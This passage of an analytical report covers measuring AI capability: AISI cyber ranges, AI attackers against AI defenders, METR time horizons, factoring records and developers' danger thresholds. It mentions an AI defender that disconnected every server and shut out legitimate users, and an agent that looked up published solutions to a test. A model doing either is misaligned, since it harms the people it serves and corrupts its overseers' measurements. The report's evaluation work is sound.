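With ten attempts per cell, a measured gain of 1.42 is barely consistent with no gain. With a hundred, evaluators can show that both sides improved, but can detect only a large departure from the simple model. Detecting the small departure in the example (44% predicted, 40% observed) would take about 5,500 attempts per cell. Repeated attempts on one network also measure performance only on that network, so evaluators should spread the attempts over many networks and use the same networks in every cell.

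A cell at 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so it gives only a limit on the true success rate. If the old attacker fails in all 100 attempts against the new defence, its true success rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

Each attacker also needs the same budget against both defences, and each defence needs the same budget against both attackers. This is difficult because matching budgets in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) does not necessarily match them in money or time. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one attack attempt of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With equal spending, DeepSeek V4-Pro could make about 70 attempts for each Claude attempt.

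The software used to run a model also affects its results. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one of 18 models, Claude Mythos, finished breaking into a live test network, until a cheap piece of software for running the models closed the gap. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports that a good match of model and software improved results in attack-and-defence contests by up to 2.6 times. If only the new attacker gets the new software, the attacker's gain in the cross-table will include the software's contribution. That is fine for comparing whole systems, but wrong for comparing models. Running the old model with the new software as well would separate the model's effect from the software's.

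Even the 23 matches between copies of one model weren't perfectly balanced. The agents on Team 1 read 36% more tokens than those on Team 2, yet Team 2 won nine of the eleven matches that had a winner. A split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time between equal teams, so it may be luck. But Balassone and colleagues did not randomise the order of the agents, and people sometimes intervened to guide them. They could easily have swapped the sides in half of the matches as a precaution.

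### Fixed targets: from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Few evaluators publish a full cross-table of attackers and defenders. Most test each new attacker against the same target, which fills in only one column. A higher success rate then means a better attacker, unless chance or a change in budget explains it.

The best-known targets of this kind are the *cyber ranges* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. These are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. In one range, The Last Ones, the model attacks a small, weakly defended company network and tries to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so a model can earn partial credit without completing it. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial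 control system.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
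| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first result for GPT-5.5 and was published when no model had yet solved Cooling Tower. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the other results for the first two ranges.

Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences reliably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would still appear about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, since no earlier model had succeeded on it.

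The Last Ones soon stopped separating the best models. Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete it in April 2026, and according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close to completing it as a matter of course. It is still useful lower down the field, where it put open models about seven months behind the leading closed ones. (AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that recent models exceeded its earlier trends.)

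The Zero Energy range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra has eleven runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

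The result is strong evidence of an absolute gain. All three models faced the same network, and luck can't explain a change from no successes to 23 out of 23. But the result gives only a lower limit on the size of the gain. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 74%, and a model far better than GPT-6.2 Astra would also get a perfect score on Zero Energy.

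It is also hard to put The Last Ones and Zero Energy on one scale. As with linked benchmarks, this requires models that score in the middle on both, but GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones and made no progress on Zero Energy. AISI could test models whose ability falls between GPT-5.6 Sol's and GPT-6 Astra's, if any exist, or give partial credit for progress through Zero Energy.

Time and cost still separate models that always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Success also depends on the test's time and token limits. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so every run would have failed in a 15-minute match like those on Hack The Box. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have cut off more than half of its successful runs.

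### What the models did not have to overcome

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the limits that AISI set out in its technical report. Some of them concern the target:

- Automatic protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One group of Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
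- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike those of most organisations.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

AISI had switched off the attacking models' safeguards against misuse, so the results show capabilities that members of the public may not be able to use. The attackers had a narrow goal. A fault in the network's configuration also let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

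The foothold makes Zero Energy easier than its design suggests, but it doesn't affect the comparison between models if the fault was there in every run. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had the same advantage and still failed. If AISI corrects the fault, that changes the test, and old scores won't be comparable with new ones until AISI reruns some of the same models.

A more serious limitation is that no one is there to notice the attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success on network attack tests, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85%. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. If that category measures the ability to avoid detection, the skill that matters most against an alert defender hardly improved. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.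 This does not contradict AISI's result on Zero Energy, which AISI calls its hardest range, because "hardened" describes a different target in each test.

### Adding a live defender

In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue that tests probably now need active defenders, because simpler settings have become too easy for AI agents. They add that such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. The skill of human defenders is especially hard to keep constant, since they learn from the attacks they see.

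Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used AI agents instead. They ran the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, with and without an AI defender. The defender was either another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 or a smaller model called alias2-mini. For the networks of 6 and 30 computers, the table shows the results with one defending agent controlling every computer.

| Network | No AI defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
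|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Company network | 11 computers taken over in 4.2 hours | 6 in 12.2 hours | 11 in 4.8 hours |
| Network of two organisations | 16 computers taken over in about 48 hours | 0 in 6.9 hours | 0 in 4.7 hours |

The most useful comparison comes from the company network, where the stronger defender tripled the time the attacker needed and nearly halved the number of computers it took over, though the attacker still won. The weaker defender made almost no difference. Each figure comes from a single session, except those without a defender, which come from the better of two, so chance could explain part of the gap.

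The zeros are weaker evidence of defensive skill than they appear. On the network of 30 computers, the defenders disconnected every server, which blocked legitimate users as well as the attacker. The test did not score uptime, so the defenders lost no points for this. These defences failed by the stricter standard used in the 23 matches.

On the network of two organisations, the attacker had about 48 hours over five sessions without a defender and less than seven hours with one. Without a defender, it took over only 3 computers in a session of about four hours and 8 in one of about eleven, so the shorter time explains part of the difference between the results with and without a defender. When alias2-mini was defending, the attack failed mainly because of strong passwords and other protections already in place. The defender had put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the ones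 it was supposed to protect.

The paper's summary gives the attacker's success rate with a defender present as 0–55%, but its results include higher rates. The attacker gained control of 11 of 13 computers (85%) when alias2-mini defended the company network, and captured 60–70% of the flags on the network of 30 computers when a defender protected only one of them.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a test with AI defenders will stay hard as models improve, because attackers and defenders benefit from the same progress. Their experiments don't test this, since Claude Opus 4.6 was the only attacker in every match against defenders. If they are right, the test will keep separating stronger attackers from weaker ones at any given time, but it will be a poor record of progress, because attackers can improve without scoring higher when defenders improve too.

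A fixed range shows absolute gains clearly until the best models solve it every time, which happened in the first published test of Zero Energy. Solutions to fixed targets can also leak. On a public practice network, one agent in the same study reached 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers threw out the run because the agent had looked up published solutions. They could confirm only 14 of the flags as its own work.

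Evaluators can get much of the benefit of both by freezing the defender. They save an AI defender with its model, instructions, tools and budget, and put the same one into the range for every new attacker. Each attacker then faces three conditions:

1. The range without a defender, which links the result to earlier tests.
2. The range with the saved defender, which shows whether the attacker has become better at beating an active defence.
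3. The range with the best current defender, which shows the present balance between attack and defence.

The first two conditions measure absolute capability, and the third gives a relative score. Whether a danger threshold should follow attack skill or the risk that remains after defence is a separate question. Running last year's attacker in the third condition completes a cross-table. Like any anchor, the saved defender should be an open-weight model, and evaluators will need to add a stronger defender before the saved one becomes too easy to beat.

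The test also has to count the harm a defence does. Suppose the new defence in the cross-table blocks the old attacker in 85 of 100 attempts but takes the service down in 25 of those 85. That leaves 60 successes, the same as an old defence that blocked 60 attempts and never caused an outage. Running the new defence with ordinary users and no attacker would show how often it causes outages by itself.

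These tests are expensive but feasible. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 100 attempts in one condition would cost about $17,000 for the attacker alone. Running the attempts one after another would take about 64 days, so evaluators would need many identical copies of the range to run them in parallel.

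## Measuring capability by task length, cost and physical results

Evaluators can't use a fixed network or a saved defender to compare attackers that beat it every time. Some measures of capability need no opponent. Evaluators can record how long a task would take a person, the size in bits of a number a system helps to factor, how much money it raises for charity, or what each success costs. Units such as hours and bits stay the same from year to year, but the tasks, people and budgets behind the figures can change.

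### From timed experts to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

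$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\ln\frac{h}{t}$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other reliability p follows from the same curve:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model succeeds on 94% of 15-minute tasks and 33% of 8-hour tasks, which are odds of 16 to 1 and 1 to 2. The odds fell by a factor of 32 while the tasks became 32 times longer, so the slope is 1 and the odds equal h/t, where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. Odds of 16 to 1 at 15 minutes give a 50% horizon of 4 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 1 hour.

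The table shows this model next to one with the same 50% horizon and a gentler slope.

| Human time | Success with a slope of 1 | Success with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 40% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |
| **80% horizon** | 1 hour | 24 minutes |

The formula has the same form as the Elo curve, with the logarithm of human time replacing the opponent's rating. At a slope of 1, doubling the horizon is equivalent to gaining 120 Elo points against any given task. Because the tasks don't get harder from one model to the next, the horizon reflects all of the field's progress.

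### METR's estimates

METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of 0.6.

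By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

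These figures apply to software tasks whose answers a program can check. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. For the November update, METR also asked models to design evaluations for its own use, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough.

Faisal also relays a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam from the companies' internal data. For real work at 80% reliability, Naam calculated a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of that gap may arise because METR times people who are new to the task. An employee who already knows the code would finish sooner, which makes the same AI's horizon look shorter.

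The fitted curve can also mislead, because a model with strictly better results can get a shorter 50% horizon. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those few failures on easy tasks had made the curve's slope gentler, which lengthened the horizon because there were few long tasks to constrain the fit.

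Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

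The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, accounted for the uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time wouldn't change. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if the times were right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for the longest ones, the trend would show one more doubling than actually occurred.

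### AISI's cyber series

The UK AI Security Institute uses the same approach for hacking. Its narrow cyber suite contains self-contained tasks, such as working out how a program functions or breaking into a web application. The institute measures the horizon at 80% reliability. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

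In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model changed that estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it could not yet tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

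Small differences in doubling time add up quickly:

| Series and date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The cyber series is weakest for its longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth whenever AISI allowed it more tokens. But a model able to solve just 80% of such tasks would still have a 26% chance of solving all of a random six, so these results give little indication of the task length at which success starts to fall. AISI had also timed people on only about a third of the tasks in the suite, with few timings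 for the six longest, and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

### What a fixed budget buys and costs

AISI runs each model with simple software and limits it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps scores in a range that distinguishes models, and it means a higher score comes from the model rather than a larger token budget.

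A fixed token cap can understate what models can do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expected performance to keep improving beyond that. It also found that recent models gain the most from extra tokens. A fixed cap therefore understates new models' ability more than old ones', and probably understates the rate of improvement as well.

Invented success rates for two models show the effect:

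| | 2.5 million tokens | 25 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 60% | 85% |

The new model gains about 140 Elo points over the old one at the small budget and about 300 at the large one. Comparing the old model at the small budget with the new one at the large budget would give a gain of about 370 points, but would combine the effects of the model and the budget. Evaluators should run both models at both budgets if they can. If they can add only one condition, I'd choose the newest model at a budget close to what a serious attacker would spend.

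METR instead picks suitable software for each model and checks that the model had enough tokens. This gives a better measure of what the model can do, but some of the growth in METR's series may come from improvements in that software rather than in the models.

### Factoring records

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Its inventors' company published a fixed list of challenge numbers, and anyone can check a claimed solution by multiplying the factors. The public record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number (Cook (2026), *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help and published the factors (Weis (2026), *RSA-896*).

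Bits are a fixed unit, but each extra bit adds more than the same amount of work. The best known method for numbers of this size, the general number field sieve, takes time roughly proportional to

$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

where N is the number to factor. By this formula each of the two new records took about 2.6 times as much work as the one before, or 6.7 times in all. A 1024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one. For 2048 bits, the size in common use, the factor is 35 billion, which matches the estimate on the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*.

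The RSA-896 factorization used the same mathematics as the 2020 record. SciTechDaily reports that the team behind that record ran a free program called CADO-NFS on several computer clusters. According to a Japanese account of Weis's work, technews (2026), *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, Claude adapted the program to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and managed the computation on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the total at ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

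Hardware clearly accounts for a good deal. Paderborn University's factoring program gives a sense of scale, because the university timed the same code on the same 100-digit number with different processors. It took 2 minutes 20 seconds on an A100 and 51 seconds on the newer H100 (Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*). That is 2.7 times faster from one change of chip, about as much as the extra work between one record and the next. (The program uses a different method, so this is only a rough guide.)

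Claude's contribution was mainly engineering, and nobody has published how long people would have needed to do it without AI. Two records fell in 16 days after more than six years without a new one, which suggests that the need for this engineering work had been delaying progress. But records can also last for years because nobody tries to break them, and few people with thousands of spare GPUs may have tried.

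Evaluators could use factoring to measure AI by giving each system the 2020 version of CADO-NFS, the same GPUs and one week to improve the program, and timing the result on a new 512-bit number. Any speed-up would then come from the AI system's work.

### Money raised for charity

Persuasion is harder to measure in fixed units because it always involves people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In a further study with real money, AI was nearly three times as effective at raising donations.

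The amount donated is a natural unit, but "three times as effective" is a relative score that also depends on how well the canvassers do. Suppose AI raises £3 per conversation this year and canvassers raise £1. Next year AI raises £3.75, and a new group of canvassers, perhaps trained with AI, raises £1.50. The ratio falls from 3 to 2.5 although AI raises 25% more. The conversations were also typed, which may not suit canvassers who normally work in person. Using a different firm or a spoken test could change the ratio without any change in the AI.

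Researchers who repeat the study should therefore publish the amount raised per conversation and keep the charity, the sum participants can give away and the recruitment method the same. The public may become more generous or more wary of chatbots between studies. To help detect such changes, researchers could show the same written appeal to a separate group each time and retest a saved copy of the old model.

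### Cost per success

Once a task is within reach, the price of doing it matters for how many people can. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and it succeeds with probability p, then the expected cost of a success is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c+v}{p}$$

With two invented models, the cost of checking reverses the comparison:

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $2 | $20 |
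| Success rate | 20% | 80% |
| Cost per success if checking is free | $10 | $25 |
| Cost per success if each check costs $50 | $260 | $88 |

An attacker can check whether a break-in worked at almost no cost, so a cheap model may be more dangerous than a strong one in attacks. Someone who needs an expert to check every answer would be better off with the strong model.

These averages hide the risk of a long run of failures, so it is better to ask what it costs to reach a fixed reliability. If attempts are independent, the number needed for reliability R is

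$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-R)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 95% chance of at least one success, the cheap model needs 14 attempts and the strong one needs 2. If checking the results costs nothing, a user would have to set aside $28 for the cheap model or $40 for the strong one.

In practice, attempts at one task are far from independent. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, one attempt solves 50% of the tasks. Two attempts solve 58%, not the 75% predicted by the formula for independent attempts. More attempts can't raise the share above 67%, so 80% reliability is out of reach however many are made. Evaluators should therefore measure the share of tasks that a system solves within each budget, rather than calculate it from the average success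 rate.

Costs can also fall because a developer cuts its prices. The median run on Zero Energy cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra, but without token counts for both models, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from greater efficiency. Publishing token counts and prices separately would show how much each contributed.

### Signs that a measure is failing

Saturation usually shows first in the upper limit of the confidence interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an estimate of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite had too few tasks that the model failed.

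If tasks have leaked into a model's training data, the model should do better on public tasks than on private ones. When METR left out its public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the change was within 5–10%. The larger drop suggests a leak, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation problems like the ones that caused the gap. A handful of tasks can move a horizon this far without any cheating. Developers can also prepare for a kind of task without seeing the actual tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from 1 to 4 hours, and that their topics were public.

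Human timings are noisy and sometimes missing. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's tasks had no valid ones. Based on the spread METR measured, the 95% error range is a factor of about 4.6 in either direction for one person's time, nearly 8 for an expert's estimate, and about 2.1 for the mean of four people's times. These errors partly cancel over many tasks, but much less over only six long tasks.

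The last sign is a ranking that changes with the set-up. If two models swap places when evaluators double the budget or change the software the models run in, the evaluators should publish the results for each set-up.

### Extending a series without breaking it

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people 8 hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. METR keeps the old and new series on one page, which lets readers see whether a jump in the trend comes from the models or from the new tasks.

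Evaluators should add longer tasks while the best models still fail some of the old ones, and run several older models on both the old and new suites. Suppose three models have horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours on the old suite and 1.5, 3 and 6 hours on the new one. The ratio is constant, so multiplying the old figures by 0.75 puts both sets on one scale. If the new horizons are instead 2, 2.8 and 4 hours, the horizon doubles once from the first model to the third, rather than twice. No single factor can then convert one series to the other, so evaluators should report them separately.

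Evaluators need to keep every raw result. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. It could recalculate the horizons of all the earlier models because it had kept the records of their attempts. Tasks that need judgement should form a separate series, since mixing them in would change what the horizon measures.

Timing people on the tasks is the hardest part to keep up. Having four people each complete a week-long task takes 160 working hours, so fifty such tasks would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, so will the hours needed. Faisal reports that most human times in METR's new suite are already estimates. It would take less time to have people complete a random sample of the long tasks and use their times to correct the estimates for the rest. As with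 the forecasting panels, some of these people should work without AI help so that the reference stays fixed.

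## Setting danger thresholds that do not move with the field

Capability measurements are most useful for safety when someone has decided in advance which results should lead to action. A *danger threshold* is a level of capability at which a developer plans to add safeguards, delay a release or stop training. Developers often define these levels by *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with some other set of tools. If those other tools keep improving, a model can become far more dangerous without its uplift rising.

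A *fixed-task threshold* does not move with the field because it is defined by something the model must be able to do, such as break into a particular test network. A *dated baseline* compares the model with the tools people had in a stated year. A *marginal threshold* compares the model with other models people can already get.

### Two uplifts from one test

Suppose 10% of people succeed at a dangerous task with 2021 tools, 45% succeed with today's public models, and 55% succeed with a new model. The new model's uplift is 45 points over the 2021 tools but only 10 points over the public models.

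Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. If 1,000 people a year attempted the task, releasing the new model would raise the number of successes from 450 to 550, so withholding it would prevent 100. With 2021 tools, only 100 would have succeeded. Anyone preparing for the attacks needs to know about all 550, whichever model made them possible.

Now suppose the rise from 10% to 55% took four releases, and every developer had promised stronger safeguards for a model with an uplift of 25 points.

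| Release | People who succeed | Uplift over 2021 tools | Margin over the best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 12 points | 12 points |
| Second | 33% | 23 points | 11 points |
| Third | 45% | 35 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 55% | 45 points | 10 points |

The third release crosses the threshold if the baseline is 2021. If the baseline is the best earlier model, no release ever does. Yet the margins add up to the whole uplift, because each release becomes the baseline for the next:

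$$p_n - p_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Here p₀ is the success rate with 2021 tools and pᵢ is the rate with the i-th release.

A marginal threshold can become impossible to cross. Once public models reach 80%, a perfect model would beat them by only 20 points.

Small margins also take larger studies to measure, just as it takes more games to tell which of two closely matched players is better. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 45% from one of 55%, researchers need about 390 people in each group, while distinguishing 10% from 55% takes fewer than 20 per group.

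Dated baselines are also hard to recreate. Researchers can give a control group archived manuals and software and block its access to AI, but they can't recruit people who have learned nothing from chatbots since 2021. If that learning helps the control group, the study will understate the uplift.

### What the frameworks compare models with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets its threshold for novel weapons at a model that could replace scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only "the best AI models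 as of 2023".

OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The table compares some of the thresholds in the three documents.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | Nothing (fixed task) |
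| OpenAI, High biology and chemistry | Help novices create known threats | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Help as much as a strong mid-career research engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, lowest weapons tier in the 2026 document | Give minimal advantage, or minor help to experts | Public information or search engines, with no date |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace scarce specialists | Best models of 2023 |
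| Anthropic, automated research | Double the pace of AI progress | Progress without significant AI contributions |

Because OpenAI's lowest tier uses an undated baseline, a model could fit both that tier and the next. Search engines now include AI answers, and public information includes instructions written by AI. A model could therefore offer minimal advantage over today's search engines, as in the lowest tier, while giving novices far more help than they had in 2021, as in the next. Dating the baselines for both tiers would remove the overlap.

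Even a fixed task can get harder over time if it is loosely described. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so meeting it takes more skill each time operators improve their security.
Naming a saved test network would keep the standard constant.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can remain uncrossed even when AI does most of the work. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI progress stayed at a constant pace, even if the pace would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Suppose human researchers once produced 10 units of progress a year. They now produce 4 because the remaining problems are harder, and AI adds 6. The total is still 10, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady total doesn't suggest. That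 is a sensible aim, but anyone tracking what AI can contribute to research needs to know AI's contribution as well as the total.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also identifies capability levels at which models would need additional safeguards. An April 2026 update to an announcement by Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This matters because a baseline offers little protection against drift if only the developer can see how it was applied.

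### Did the 2021 baseline survive?

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) released on 28 May, keeps the 2021 baseline almost word for word. OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* points to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical cyber threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that threshold, so the old fixed-task threshold was still in use during the rewrite. OpenAI's *Towards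 safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices late that month.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2021 baseline by early December. If the rewrite moves the baseline to, say, 2025, models that crossed the old threshold could fall below the new one without changing.

### When a competitor releases a similar model

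Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical capability model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it.

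The clause leaves the capability threshold where it is and changes only the response. But suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. The last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 61%, so the limit on overall risk is the main protection against a large reduction in safeguards. Several smaller reductions could still add up to a meaningful increase in risk, even if none of them caused one alone.

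Anthropic changed its approach more openly. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable absolute level, whatever competitors did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the case where a competitor is close behind and has weak protection, which is when commercial pressure would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing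 in other cases.

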